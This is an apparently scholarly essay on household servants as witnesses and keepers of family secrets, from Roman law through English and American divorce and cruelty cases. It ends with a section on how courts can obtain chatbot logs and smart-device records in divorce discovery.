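The main exception to the duty to answer covered lawyers. In *Holman v. Kimball*, an 1850 Vermont Supreme Court opinion, Redfield stated the English rule that the privilege of refusing to disclose confidential communications in court applied only between a client and his counsel or attorney. He did not extend it further because a wider privilege would be "embarrassing to courts", meaning that it would get in their way, and open to "the grossest abuses". He did not say what abuses he had in mind, but silencing the witnesses to a secret wedding would be a good example.

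He added that a lawyer's clerk was in the same position as the lawyer, but only because of the client's relation to the lawyer, and had no privilege of his own. So a court could not make the clerk reveal what was in a client's letters, but it could make the lawyer's housemaid say whether her master had slept at home. The maid might be as trustworthy as the clerk, but the law was protecting the client's access to legal advice, and she had nothing to do with that.

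Grosser-Ljubanovic (2018), in *Legal Professional Privilege*, traces the privilege to the need to protect people facing legal complexities they did not understand. A lawyer can't help a client who doesn't tell him the facts, including the embarrassing ones, but a maid can do her work without being told about an affair.

This does not fully explain where the courts drew the line. Patients also need to be honest with their surgeons, yet Hawkins had no privilege, and the only reason Mansfield gave for the difference was that it was the law. Grosser-Ljubanovic notes that lawyers used the privilege to defend their own status, which may be part of the explanation. The same argument from need now comes up about conversations with AI systems, because people confide in them to get help.

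One could also argue for the mistress that information people can't avoid giving away deserves more protection than information they hand over deliberately. She chose what to tell her lawyer, but she couldn't choose what the person who emptied her basin and made her bed would notice. But in *Hawkins v. Hawkins*, the Maryland judges saw that the servants were the only likely witnesses to a husband's violence. A servants' privilege would have protected wives from embarrassment but left some unable to prove that their husbands beat them. If the privilege had belonged to the employer, as the lawyer's privilege exists for the client, a violent husband could have used it to stop the cook from testifying.

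A new privilege for housemaids would have been much harder to defend than the lawyers' privilege, which itself had serious critics. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish it because it could conceal injustice. John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence, defended it but conceded that people abused it.

### Slaves' evidence in Roman law

Roman law started from the opposite position and generally barred a household's slaves from giving evidence against their owner. *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932) translates the relevant passages from the Digest, a collection of earlier jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. Where the rule applied, a court could not question a slave for evidence against his owner, with or without torture, even if the owner offered him for questioning. The rule still protected an owner who had sold the slave,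 and an accuser could not get around it by depositing the slave's price.

None of this gave the slave a right to silence. The rule protected the owner, and a court could torture the same slave in other people's cases. The jurist Paulus warned judges not to trust a slave who accused his master voluntarily, because masters' safety should not depend on "the discretion of their slaves".

Treason was one exception and adultery was another. A law of the emperor Augustus made adultery a crime and gave the husband or the woman's father the first right to prosecute, within sixty days of the divorce. The court could then question under torture the slaves of the accused man and woman, and slaves their parents had given them to use.

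"The question" meant torture. Officials tortured slaves who were not accused of anything, in front of the accuser and the accused, to make them describe what they had seen in the house. A judge set a value on the slaves beforehand. If the accused was acquitted, the owner, but not the slaves, received compensation for any who had died or been injured under torture.

An owner might try to avoid this by freeing a slave who knew too much, since a free person was normally much harder to torture. To keep such witnesses available, the law barred a woman from freeing or selling her slaves for sixty days after a divorce. The ban also covered slaves she acquired after the divorce and those her parents or grandparents had provided to serve her. It did not apply if the marriage had ended by agreement or with the husband's death. One jurist complained that sixty days was too short, because an adultery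 trial could hardly finish in that time.

After the torture, the state confiscated the slaves. According to the Digest, slaves who expected to go back to the accused would be afraid to tell the truth. The state took even those who had denied everything, so that none would hold out in the hope of a reward from the owner. This cut the tie between witness and household, but only by giving the slave a new owner. English and American judges had a similar worry about maids who depended on a litigant for wages.

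In another passage, a slave confessed to a killing he had not committed because he was afraid of being sent back to his master. When the truth came out, the emperors ordered his sale on condition that he never come under that master's power again.

Roman lawyers knew that torture produced bad evidence. Ulpian, whose writings make up much of the Digest, called it "weak and dangerous, and inimical to the truth", because some people could endure anything and others would tell any lie to make it stop. The emperor Hadrian said that judges should torture slaves only when other evidence had almost proved the case. His predecessor Trajan told interrogators to ask who had committed a crime, not whether a particular man had done it, because naming him would suggest the answer. Even without a leading question, a tortured slave could often guess whom the accuser wanted her to name.

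### The French rule

Under article 251 of the French Civil Code of 1803, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), a party to a divorce case could not have a witness rejected merely for being a relative or domestic servant of the spouses. The court was to give such testimony whatever weight it thought reasonable.

English church courts had reached a similar result centuries earlier, though less directly. White explains that medieval procedure in theory barred a party from calling his own servants, but the other side could object only after they had testified, by arguing that the judge should not trust them. In a dispute over a parish that began in 1267, one party objected to a witness on the grounds that he was under the command of a woman who favoured the other side. The judge still had the man's testimony and could decide what it was worth, as Article 251 later required French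 judges to do openly.

The medieval bar and the French article were both about the reliability of servants' testimony. The bar protected a litigant from the other side's loyal servants, who might lie for their employer. It did nothing for a servant called to testify against her employer, where the conflict over household secrets is sharpest. Article 251 likewise settled whether a spouse could keep a servant's evidence out, but gave the servant no right to withhold it.

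The article did make an exception for the couple's children and other descendants, whose evidence either spouse could still challenge. It gave no reason. The drafters may have wanted to spare children from taking sides between their parents, or thought that a parent could influence them too easily. A nursemaid might feel much the same conflict and be just as easy to influence, but the exception did not cover her.

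## What did discretion require of a servant outside court?

Most servants never had to testify. More often, they had to decide what to say when a neighbour, another servant or one of the spouses asked about the family, with no judge to make them answer. Three advice books published between the 1740s and the 1820s set out rules for this.

The earliest is *A Present for a Servant-Maid* (1743) by the English novelist Eliza Haywood, now in Haywood's *Self-Help Omnibus* (2026). In *The Complete Servant* (1825), Samuel and Sarah Adams drew on fifty years in service. He had risen from footboy to house-steward, and she from maid of all work to housekeeper. In *The House Servant's Directory* (1827), Robert Roberts addressed two young men about to enter service in Boston. Roberts was an African-American butler to some of the city's leading families, according to the New England Historical Society's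 article of the same name.

The writers also had employers in mind. The Adamses dedicated their book to the heads of families. Roberts's publishers urged employers to give every house servant a copy, and they printed a letter of praise from his late employer, Christopher Gore, who had ordered six dollars' worth. Like the written rules that developers now give AI systems, these books show what somebody wanted done, and actual conduct could be quite different. Writing about early modern attacks on women in *Household Politics*, Herzog (2013) argues that people rarely insist on something everybody already accepts. By the same reasoning, Haywood's advice to maids to keep quiet suggests that some of them did not.

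### What the advice books forbade

Haywood told maids never to repeat even the "smallest and most trivial action" in the house, because a maid cannot judge which facts are trivial. Her remark may fit with something others have said and allow "prying people" to guess things she never meant to reveal. Suppose a maid tells a neighbour that her master spent Tuesday night at his brother's. This is harmless until the neighbour hears from a coachman that a gentleman called on the mistress that evening. Courts combined small facts in much the same way to prove adultery.

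Her other reasons concerned the maid's own interests. Talking could do the maid no good, and people who caught her "blabbing small things" would assume she couldn't keep larger ones to herself.

Haywood also wanted maids to defend their employers. A maid who heard somebody run down her mistress should contradict them, as far as truth allowed, because listening in silence amounted to agreeing. But she shouldn't report the conversation at home, because it would hurt her mistress, who might also suspect the maid of prompting the remarks by complaining herself.

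Roberts mostly taught practical work, such as cleaning knives and waiting at table. When he warned servants in his own words about what they said, he was mainly protecting other servants, who could lose their living if somebody slandered them. The rule about employers is in a passage for cooks that he copied from the *Cook's Oracle*, a cookery book. Under this rule, a faithful servant would not speak disrespectfully to her employers or listen to others speak disrespectfully of them, and she would talk about everybody as if they were present.

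The same passage advises a new cook to befriend the servant who waits at table and use him as a "centinel" to find out what the diners thought of her food. So a servant could properly repeat in the kitchen some of what he overheard in the dining room. He could pass on a complaint about the soup because it helped the cook do her job, but repeating a remark about the host's debts would have been gossip.

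Discretion could also require small untruths. Roberts told servants to ask a visitor's name and check whether the employer wanted to see him. If not, they should say politely that the employer was engaged. Haywood told maids to speak "the exact truth", except when a mistress pressed them for an opinion of some person or affair. The question might be a trap, so the maid should plead ignorance and then answer as evasively as possible. Haywood called this an "innocent artifice".

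The Adamses also advised mistresses to be kind to their servants but never to talk familiarly with them, except about business or the servants' improvement. This would have limited how much of a mistress's conversation her servants could repeat, but they would still have noticed things while doing work such as making the beds.

### Exceptions for wrongdoing

Haywood generally wanted a maid to ignore other servants' faults, partly because they might retaliate by watching for hers. But if one of them did something that threatened her employers' lives or property, hiding it would make her a party to the crime. She had to be certain first and "say nothing on surmise". If an apprentice kept asking her to sit up for him late at night, she should warn him and then tell the master. If a child in her care had a fall, she should admit it immediately, even if she could see no injury. Haywood knew of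 an alderman's son whose nurse fell while carrying him downstairs when he was six weeks old. The nurse found no mark on him and assumed he was unhurt, but he never walked without crutches.

According to a note Roberts printed, many good servants had ignored fraud by fellow servants because they feared being called a "tell-tale", but anyone who could have prevented a felony and stood by was equally guilty in law. Roberts also praised Mordecai, the biblical porter who saved his king from two murderous chamberlains. These examples all concern a servant's telling the employer about a danger to the household.

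Haywood gave very different advice about danger from the employer. If a married master tried to seduce a maid, she should avoid him, then protest to him about the wrong to his wife, and finally give notice, being "very careful not to let your mistress know the motive of it". But if a lodger tried to seduce her and went beyond words, she should tell her mistress, who would rather lose the lodger than allow it.

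Haywood had two main reasons for treating the husband differently. Telling his wife would make her miserable and might destroy the marriage. The husband might also accuse the maid of throwing herself at him while he was drunk, or claim that he had only been testing her virtue. The second reason is strong, because a maid in this position had little chance of winning an argument about what had happened. But her silence also meant that the wife did not know what her husband had done and that the next maid had no warning.

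Roberts also held up Joseph as a biblical model for his readers, because Joseph's master Potiphar trusted him with everything he owned. Roberts cited the chapter but left out its ending, in which Potiphar's wife tries to seduce Joseph, he refuses, she accuses him of attacking her, and Potiphar puts him in prison.

### Gossip, informing and blackmail

Servants had plenty of chances to gossip. Haywood complained of maids who stopped on errands to talk about the family, and of friends who detained them with news of the last household they had worked in. She also warned about strangers in shops and markets who asked a maid "a thousand questions about your place" and promised her a better one. Some were thieves hoping to be invited in while the family was out, so even the hour the family went to church was useful to them.

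Some gossip, however, was a complaint about ill-treatment. Clegg (2015), in *Good to Think with*, quotes a letter from John Winter, a farmer in seventeenth-century Maine, whose wife had beaten a servant named Pryssylla. Winter had heard that Pryssylla had written home to say she had to sleep on goatskins, and he seems to have feared her "yll reports". He answered with a long list of her faults, saying that she ran off into the woods, couldn't milk a cow, and went to bed in her clothes and stockings, and that the men didn't want her to boil their kettle. He also said she had slept in his daughter's feather bed for more than a year. Even if all this was true, none of it justified the beating. A rule against telling family affairs would have stopped Pryssylla from writing to the people most likely to help her.

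Telling one spouse about the other was more dangerous, because the listener could act on it. In his history of English divorce, Lawrence Stone discussed servants as informers separately from servants as witnesses. A husband who suspected nothing would not go to court, so the servant who told him could matter more than the several who later testified. Informing was also harder to check than testimony, because a servant could hint to her master in private, without an oath, and his wife might never learn what the servant had said.

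Servants also had two people to obey. In the households the Adamses described, the husband looked after income and spending while his wife managed the house. She gave the housemaid orders, but he paid the wages. A maid who told the husband about his wife's visitors might think she was doing her duty to the person who paid her, but the wife would think the maid had betrayed her.

Informers could also profit, as Lizzie McCabe did when Mr Brown took her to dinner and the theatre. Even employers who welcomed tales had reason to distrust the servants who brought them. Haywood warned maids that even a master or mistress who made use of such stories "will not in their hearts approve" of telling them. Her later book for wives has a chapter on the weakness of encouraging tale-bearers.

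A new employer might also want to hear about the old one. But a maid who entertained her new mistress with stories about the last would give her reason to expect the same treatment. As Haywood put it, "we love the treason but hate the traitor". Discretion was harder when the new employer asked the ordinary question of why the maid had left. If she had followed Haywood's advice and fled a married master without explaining, she could not answer truthfully without exposing him. She would have to make up a reason, and her old mistress, who didn't know the real one, might give a different account.

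Finally, a servant could sell a secret or ask for money to keep it. Thomas Whitehead, the Duke of Kingston's former valet, sold his anecdotes to the public. The duchess offered Ann Cradock twenty guineas a year to live far from London, which may have been meant to buy her silence. The offer was generous, since fifty years later, according to the Adamses, a country gentleman with at least £16,000 a year was paying his lady's maid the same amount for a year's work.

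Haywood came close to recognising this power in her advice about unmarried masters. She advised a maid to leave immediately if such a man seemed likely to use force. Haywood thought he would not make the maid forfeit a month's wages, "for fear you should declare the cause" of her going. The maid need not threaten him, because he could work out what she might say. The *Cook's Oracle* passage that Roberts reprinted advises employers not to trust servants with "the secret of their own strength". The passage is about servants' importance in general, but it fits a maid with something to reveal very well.

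Nobody can say how common blackmail was, because when it worked, both sides had good reason to hide it. It was risky for the servant, since carrying out the threat would end the payments and probably ruin her chance of a reference.

### Dismissal and the character

An employer who thought a servant had talked could dismiss her. English judges treated wilful disobedience as sufficient grounds, and they applied the rule harshly. In one case, a servant had gone out against orders because a relative was ill. The judge refused to excuse her because he did not want to decide how close the relative or how serious the illness had to be. He allowed exceptions for a servant who feared for her life or feared violence from her master. If an employer had forbidden talk about the family, a servant who gossiped was presumably disobeying too.

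Losing the job was often less serious than losing the *character*, the employer's reference. Haywood assumed that no mistress worth serving would hire a maid without one. She described a maid who was slow to hand back change after shopping, though she may only have been forgetful. The mistress dismissed her at the end of the month, and the maid could not get a recommendation to another place. Roberts told his young readers that "your character is your whole fortune through life". A servant with a doubtful reputation might therefore keep quiet even about an employer she hated.

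The law left employers largely free to use this power. Lord Kenyon, a Lord Chief Justice, said that a master might feel a duty to give a character but that no law could make him do so. If he gave an honest one, judges treated it as a *privileged communication*, which meant that a servant could not win damages for defamation unless she showed that her employer had acted from malice. This differed from the lawyer's privilege, which kept confidences out of evidence.

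When a cook named Gardiner found a new place, her old master wrote her a glowing reference while his wife was ill. After recovering, the wife wrote to the new mistress about a different servant and mentioned that she had recently discovered she had been "much imposed on". The new mistress called on her and asked whether she thought Gardiner dishonest. The wife replied that she would call Gardiner's conduct very dishonest, but later wrote that she had not meant actual dishonesty, because "of that I had no actual knowledge". Gardiner sued and lost because the court held that the conversation was privileged.

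Haywood told maids to say nothing about another servant's wrongdoing unless they could prove it. The court was less strict with the cook's former mistress, who had accused the cook of dishonesty without knowing of any. It protected the mistress because she was answering another employer.

The rule made sense because a new employer was about to let a stranger into her house, and former employers would have told her very little if every criticism risked a lawsuit. False praise could also do serious harm. In one case a master knowingly gave a false character reference to a servant, who robbed his next employer and was hanged for it. A court held the first master liable to the second. Employers could avoid these risks by giving an honest opinion or none at all, but a refusal could damage the servant as much as an accusation.

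Servants who tried to get around the system faced punishment. Anyone who posed as an employer to give a forged character risked a £20 fine, or one to three months' hard labour if they could not pay. By the Adamses' figures, a maid of all work earned 12 to 14 guineas a year, so the fine was well over a year's wages.

Servants needed information about employers too. Haywood advised a maid to make enquiries before taking a place, because some respectable-looking houses were brothels whose owners met country girls off the wagons and locked them in. In an ordinary household, a violent master's current and former servants were best able to warn her about him, but Haywood had told servants not to discuss their employers' behaviour. The maid had to rely on gossip, while a mistress could write to the maid's last employer and get an answer that the courts would protect.

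A servant who warned another about a bad master could perhaps have argued that she too was speaking honestly to someone who needed to know. But she would have had to argue this in court, against someone who could probably afford a better lawyer and still controlled her character reference.

### Was discretion a form of loyalty?

Haywood thought servants should love their employers, and that not loving reasonably kind ones would be "the highest ingratitude". Some servants did love their employers. The Adamses repeat a story about Mary, an old domestic who was dying after thirty years in one household. When her mistress came to her bedside, Mary brightened and called her "my kind, my mannerly mistress". The Adamses told the story to persuade employers to be polite, which is a reason for some caution, but such affection is quite believable.

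The evidence of disloyalty also needs caution because, as Clegg points out, earlier historians relied heavily on what employers wrote. One of them, Dorothy Marshall, even cited Jonathan Swift's satirical *Directions to Servants* as evidence that servants cheated on the shopping. Employers were also more likely to write letters about indiscreet maids than discreet ones.

Loyalty is also hard to identify because a frightened servant and a devoted one may both say nothing. Haywood recommended fear, telling maids that "if you are fearful of offending, you can scarce offend at all". She also appealed to self-interest, saying that a maid who stayed eight or ten years could expect her mistress's help in setting up a business and perhaps favours for her children.

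Roberts cared a great deal about doing the job well. He wanted dinner served without noise or bustle, partly because the guests would judge the servant by it, and he had applied his standards in England, France and America. A butler like that might keep a family's secrets because he thought a good butler should. Pride in the work could be a more dependable reason for discretion than affection, since he did not have to like the family and would have the same reason to be discreet in his next house.

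One way to separate these motives is to look at servants who no longer needed anything from their employers. The Adamses had retired with enough to live on. They did not name the lady of high rank who had helped them with the book, citing "a delicate reserve", though it isn't clear whether the reserve was hers or theirs. Whitehead had also left service, but he needed money, and he published. Cradock kept the duchess's secret until it became public. Three examples cannot show what most servants did, and those who never revealed a family's secrets are the least likely to appear in any record.

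Loyalty was a poor guide when husband and wife wanted different things. When Sarah Nichols, the Codringtons' cook, carried her mistress's letters to the lieutenant, she was loyal to Mrs Codrington and arguably disloyal to the admiral. Even after refusing to carry any more, she still had to decide whether to tell the admiral.

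## Whom did servants' testimony protect, and whom did it expose?

The advice books told servants to speak up about thieves, dishonest colleagues and injured children, but none of their examples involved a master who beat his wife. A maid who took Haywood's rules seriously might have kept quiet about the beatings as well as the visitors. A wife who wanted to escape a violent husband needed her to speak about the beatings.

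### Grace Allenson's servants

In 1676, after about sixteen years of unhappy marriage, Grace Allenson asked the church court at York for a separation from her husband Charles on the ground of cruelty. The University of York's *The case of Grace Allenson c. Charles Allenson, 1676* summarises her libel, the written plea that opened the suit. She accused him of cursing and threatening her, beating her black with bruises, kicking her from one room to another and throwing her headlong down the stairs. She also said that he had attacked her while she was pregnant, and that he had finally turned her out and refused to support her and the children.

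Charles was a prosperous wine merchant and could afford to fight the case. He denied the abuse and said that he and Grace had not married in church. He claimed that she had left the house because a creditor had taken it, that he had already spent a great deal on their seven children, and that he was sickly and short of money. He also presented himself as the victim. By his account, Grace had talked of poisoning him, spat at him, hurled candlesticks and knives, and once scratched him so badly that he needed patches to cover the marks. He accused her of taking silver, jewellery and bed linen as well.

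Grace denied attacking or provoking him. She admitted taking the goods, but said some had been hers before the marriage and the rest were her clothes and linen for her baby.

The court questioned twenty-seven witnesses, including several of the couple's former servants. Frances Turner, an unmarried woman of 28, said that Grace was "very submissive, dutifull and respective" and tried not to anger her husband. Turner wondered how Grace had endured the "torment" of living with him. Margaret Green, 24, who had left the household the previous Martinmas, in November, described Charles's impossible demands. She also remembered that once, when Grace was ill, he had deliberately disturbed her by making a racket with a bedstaff, a wooden stave from the bed. Grace's libel had left this incident out.

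Only one witness, Margaret Redmaine, a friend of both spouses, was easier on Charles. She had seen no violence, and she said Grace gave him "tart replyes" and called him a rogue when he called her a quean, an insult meaning roughly a whore. But a friend could easily miss what a live-in maid saw, and tart replies are much less serious than knives and poison. The rector, Lucas Mawburne, thought Charles would have done Grace some mischief if she had not put up with all his ill humours. In December the court granted her the separation, and her proctor presented a bill for her expenses, which the losing side usually paid.

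Turner's praise of Grace is the weaker part of this evidence. Bailey (1999), in *Breaking the conjugal vows*, found that wives in these suits regularly described themselves as mild, dutiful and anxious to please, because their case required it. Green's story about the bedstaff is more convincing because it is odd and specific, and somebody inventing cruelty would probably have made up something worse. Neither woman still depended on Charles for her wages.

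### Who sued, and for what

In the surviving papers of the York and Durham church courts from 1660 to 1800, Bailey found 47 cruelty suits, all brought by wives, and 23 adultery suits, 21 of them brought by husbands. If servants in the north of England had all refused to testify, they would have weakened more wives' cases than husbands'. The split is very lopsided, but the numbers are small for 140 years and depend on which papers survived.

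The law of cruelty made wives especially dependent on people who had been in the house. Until the end of the eighteenth century, a wife had to show that the violence was extreme and repeated. Bailey notes that the pleadings concentrated on incidents where someone had witnessed the violence or the marks it left. A beating that nobody could date or confirm might therefore never reach the judge. In a 1740 draft of Jane Gomeldon's libel, the date of one beating is left blank, and someone has asked in the margin for as many particular days as possible.

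Witnesses also helped decide whether a beating counted as cruelty. Foyster explains in *Marital Violence* that onlookers often asked a husband why he had hit his wife, because some failure on her part could make the violence look like legitimate correction. When Rachael Norcott of Essex sued in 1666, her witnesses stressed that her husband was "causelessly" violent. The same concern with the wife's conduct helps explain why Charles Allenson complained about his wife's tongue and why Turner insisted on her meekness. The servants' testimony protected Grace, but similar testimony might have done less for a wife with a worse temper.

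A good case did not guarantee protection either. Wives' separation suits reached a sentence less often than husbands', though some wives may have sued mainly to warn their husbands or make them agree to maintenance. When Elizabeth Finch sued at Durham in 1779, the judge asked whether her husband would take her back and treat her properly. Her husband agreed, but she refused because she feared more violence, and the judge rejected her request for alimony and costs.

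### Privacy as a reason to do nothing

Some nineteenth-century American judges let a husband off despite good evidence that he had hit his wife, because they thought exposing the family would do more harm.

In North Carolina, a wife often could not prove her husband's violence through her own testimony. Beulah Hussey told a jury that her husband, William, had kicked her leg and punched her head and side. But *State vs. William Hussey* (1852) established that a wife could not testify to a beating unless her husband had inflicted or threatened a lasting injury, so proving a lesser beating required someone else who had seen it.

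*The Rule of Love* (Siegel, 1996) analyses *State v. Rhodes* (1868), in which a man had hit his wife three times with a switch. The trial judge found him not guilty, believing that a husband had the right to do this. The state's Supreme Court disagreed about the right but upheld the verdict, because it would not punish "trifling violence" if that meant "raising the curtain upon domestic privacy".

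Siegel argues that such judges were thinking mainly of respectable families. In *Rhodes*, the court supposed that people in a "hovel" would not care about insults, but that in the higher ranks "exposure is ruin". Three years later, Alabama's Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a freed slave for beating his wife without mentioning privacy. If Siegel is right, the privacy argument was strongest for the households most likely to have servants who could testify.

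The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from a case the husband lost. In *State v. Richard Oliver* (1874), Oliver came home drunk, complained about the bacon, threw the coffee pot into a corner and went out to cut two switches. He hit his wife five times, leaving bruises that lasted two weeks. Other people there told him to stop, and he did, saying he would otherwise have "worn her out". The court wrote that if a husband had shown no malice or cruelty and done no permanent injury, it was better "to draw the curtain, shut out the public gaze". But it found malice and cruelty here, and upheld his conviction and ten-dollar fine. A Maine court later quoted the phrase when dismissing a suit between spouses, according to vLex's notes on *State v. Oliver*.

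Other people in a house could protect a woman long before a trial, as Oliver's remark also suggests. In England in 1697, for example, Anna Barlow called for her maidservant because a visiting rector had become threatening (Couling, *Allies, Accomplices, Avengers*, 2022).

Historians disagree about how many judges accepted the privacy argument. Nadelhaft (2008), in *'The Public Gaze and the Prying Eye'*, objects that the evidence for it comes from too few cases, most of them southern. Judges elsewhere agreed that family matters were often private, but they did not think this excused abuse, and neither did the Maryland judges in *Hawkins*.

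*Judicial Patriarchy and Domestic Violence* (Katz, 2015) reports that early twentieth-century judges regularly fined and imprisoned wife beaters. In 1907 a Pennsylvania judge dragged one of these men outside, handcuffed him to a post and flogged him with a belt. Katz thinks Siegel relied too heavily on suits in which wives sought damages from their husbands. Judges disliked those suits because they seemed to upset the order of marriage, but the same judges might readily punish a violent husband in a criminal court. Siegel's main cases are several decades older than Katz's, so both could be largely right about their own periods.

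Judges also had other reasons for not acting. In New York in 1863, Hannah Solomon said that her husband had kicked her several times, tried to break her arm and pulled a chair from under her while she was holding her child. The judge doubted her, but said that even if she was telling the truth she ought to forgive him, because spouses "should bear long and patiently with each other". Nadelhaft describes the case in his later book, *The Public Gaze and the Prying Eye* (2019), and says that only a minority of courts took this view. Still, *Rhodes* is a serious warning about privacy, because the court did nothing even though it accepted that the husband had hit his wife without any real provocation.

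### Testimony for the husband

A wife whose husband accused her of adultery had good reason to wish the servants had kept quiet. English law also made their evidence more useful to him than to her. The 1857 Act set unequal grounds for divorce (Aston, 2022, *Petitions to the Court*), so a maid who had seen each spouse in bed with a lover could have won a divorce for the husband but not for the wife.

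Husbands also usually had more money. Bailey found that lawyers in the northern church courts described unfaithful husbands and wives in the same language. She thinks financial inequality mattered more, since married women struggled to pay for a defence.

Mary Manwaring, whose husband sued her for adultery in 1761, did defend herself. In a letter to her proctor two years later, she set out the problems with the evidence of her alleged lover and several other witnesses, and described collecting information to use against them. She ended by saying the task was hard on "a poor helpless Ill used Woman", but the letter is so businesslike that Bailey reasonably finds this description unconvincing. The case lasted several years, and a wife who could not pay for that long might have had to leave the same witnesses unchallenged.

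A husband could also influence the witnesses through their wages. Mr Brown filled his house with servants who would testify for him, and the most important witness in the Cunliffe case was working for the husband's friend. Neither fact proves that any particular servant lied, but the wives had no similar influence over the witnesses.

Evidence of adultery could defeat even a wife who had proved her husband's cruelty. Schneider describes Harriet Ricketts, who won her case in the Divorce Court in 1885 by proving her husband's cruelty, adultery and desertion. The Queen's Proctor, an official who looked for falsehood in divorce cases, then took up her husband's accusation that she had committed adultery with Silas Beasly. She had told the police, in a statement about a traffic accident, that she was married to Beasly. She explained that her husband kept coming to her workplace to abuse her, and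 that she had used Beasly's name to hide from him.

The court did not accept this, and Ricketts stayed married to the man she was hiding from, partly because of a statement about a road accident. The same rule applied to husbands who petitioned, but it was especially dangerous for anyone trying to escape a violent spouse.

### From the courtroom to the bookshop

Church courts examined witnesses in private, but publishers sold accounts of the cases. *Trials for Adultery*, a 1780 collection of London church court cases, ran to at least seven volumes, judging by the citations in *Impotence Trials & Marital Privacy* (2009). An earlier book of proceedings, from Catherine Weld's suit against her husband Edward, of Lulworth Castle in Dorset, had reached a second edition by 1732.

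Printed accounts of criminal conversation trials also sold. Lord Mansfield, who had told the Duchess of Kingston's surgeon to answer, presided when Sir Richard Worsley sued George Bisset over Lady Worsley. The printed trial, listed in the Wellcome Collection's *Trials (Adultery)*, was advertised on its title page as containing "the whole of the evidence". An essay from the Women's History Network suggests that the pleasure of spying on other people's affairs also worked as social control. That is plausible, since anyone who read what a footman had seen through a door might wonder whether their own servants were watching.

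These books exposed servants as well as spouses. Sayers (2010), in *Publicizing Private Life*, uses them to study relations between employers and servants, and among servants. In 1785 a comic account of the Errington divorce drew on testimony from a maid, Molly Mitchell, that her mistress and a Captain Southby had left their dinner to go upstairs. The writer suggested that Southby might have been teaching Mrs Errington "the modern methods of attack and defence" (reprinted by Alpha History). Mitchell had no control over how a humorist used the answers she gave in a lawsuit.

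By the 1920s, the public gallery of the Divorce Court was so popular that people called a part-day sitting a "matinee". Ranyard (2018), in *'…this part-day sitting has been termed the "matinee"'*, describes the open hearings as a shaming ritual that newspapers extended to a much larger audience. In 1926 Parliament passed the *Judicial Proceedings (Regulation of Reports) Act* to restrict what newspapers could print, mainly to protect public morals, not the privacy of the couple or the witnesses. Ranyard found that the Act's impact varied considerably between publications.

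Divorce reporting continued. *Evidence Sold*, a 1937 report from London, told New Zealand readers about a wife who alleged that her husband had bought the evidence of the co-respondent, the man he accused of adultery with her. The judge did not believe her.

Publicity could also help a wife. Katz describes a man found guilty of wife beating in 1901 who tried to bribe the judge to stop reporters from covering his conviction. If other men feared the newspapers as much as he did, some may have held back from violence. But a wife could not expose her husband in open court without exposing much of her own life, and some wives must have decided that the exposure wasn't worth it.

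### Closed hearings in France

French courts heard divorce witnesses, including servants, behind closed doors under article 253 of the Civil Code, in the 1884 text reproduced by Criminocorpus. The public prosecutor attended, along with the spouses and up to three lawyers or friends on each side.

In a French divorce case, a maid could tell the judges about a beating without telling the whole town, which suggests an answer to the worry in *Rhodes*. The North Carolina judges in that case wrote as though they had to either expose a couple's private life to public curiosity or leave the violence alone. There are stronger reasons for an open trial in a criminal prosecution like *Rhodes*, but a court can limit its audience and still hear the evidence.

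Closed hearings protected the servant less. She had to describe her employer's behaviour with the employer in the room, and the friends could repeat what she said afterwards. In the English church courts, an examiner questioned her alone, which probably made it easier to speak against her master, but bookshops might later sell her testimony. Closed hearings also made it harder for outsiders to notice a lying witness or an unfair judge.

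### When speaking helped the weaker spouse

In the York case, servants' testimony helped Grace Allenson escape a violent husband, while in New Jersey Mrs Brown nearly lost her marriage and her reputation because of it. The York servants had left Charles Allenson's service and were supporting his wife's case, whereas Mr Brown was paying the servants who testified for him. There is no reason to think that the York servants were more virtuous.

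An honest witness could damage the case of the spouse who had called her. In *Hawkins*, the husband's witnesses confirmed that he had been violent. Paying servants was more dangerous than calling them for one side, because it gave them a reason to change their stories or to watch for things they would otherwise have ignored.

The choice of questions could mislead a court even when every witness told the truth. A maid might accurately describe a gentleman's late visits and never mention her mistress's bruises, because nobody had asked about them. If the wife could afford a lawyer, he could ask. Money therefore mattered in two ways, because one spouse could buy favourable testimony and the other might be unable to pay a lawyer to question the witnesses.

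The size of the audience usually had less effect on who won than on how much exposure the winner suffered. *Trials for Adultery* gave its readers details of what had happened in the bedroom that only the judge had needed to know.

Frances Turner could help Grace because she knew the household well. If Charles had sued for adultery instead, his proctor could have called Turner and asked who visited her mistress when Charles was out.

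## What can courts obtain from an AI system in the home?

A divorce lawyer can still question a nanny or a cleaner about who visited the house, and can also ask for records from a household speaker, a front-door camera or a chatbot that one of the spouses confided in. Most recent rulings concern chatbots, so the law on household speakers and cameras is less certain.

### What the systems keep

A smart speaker normally waits for a wake word before it sends sound to the company that runs it. It should therefore miss most family conversation, although it sometimes mistakes another word for the wake word and starts recording. A chatbot keeps what people type or say to it, along with its replies.

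These products create several kinds of record. A *recording* is the original sound or video, and a *transcript* is the text that speech-recognition software makes from it. A *log* lists events and their times, such as each message a user typed or the minute somebody unlocked the front door. A *summary* is text that an AI writes about any of these, including the notes some chatbots store to remember a user's circumstances. Summaries can contain guesses. If a woman asks about rented flats, school places and lawyers' fees, an assistant might note that she is planning to leave her husband, although she never said so.

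Companies reserve broad rights over this material. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York said that Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 let the company collect users' messages to its chatbot Claude and Claude's replies, train on them, and disclose personal data in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relied on similar terms when it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that they "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

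A court can obtain only what still exists, so a company's deletion schedule can matter as much as the law. Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI used to keep even "temporary" ChatGPT conversations on its systems for 30 days.

### Asking the spouse, then the company

Suppose a wife in Colorado thinks her husband hid money from her and threatened her, and that he discussed both with ChatGPT. She doesn't have to prove misconduct to get a divorce there, but hidden money affects how the court divides the property, and threats affect arrangements for the children.

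The wife's lawyer would first tell the husband to preserve his AI chats, then send him a formal request for the relevant ones. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) recommends asking the other party for chats before asking the company, because parties must produce relevant records in their "possession, custody, or control". A husband who can log in and download his chat history probably controls it. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a federal court applied this reasoning to text messages that a pager company stored for the city, and ordered the city to authorise their release.

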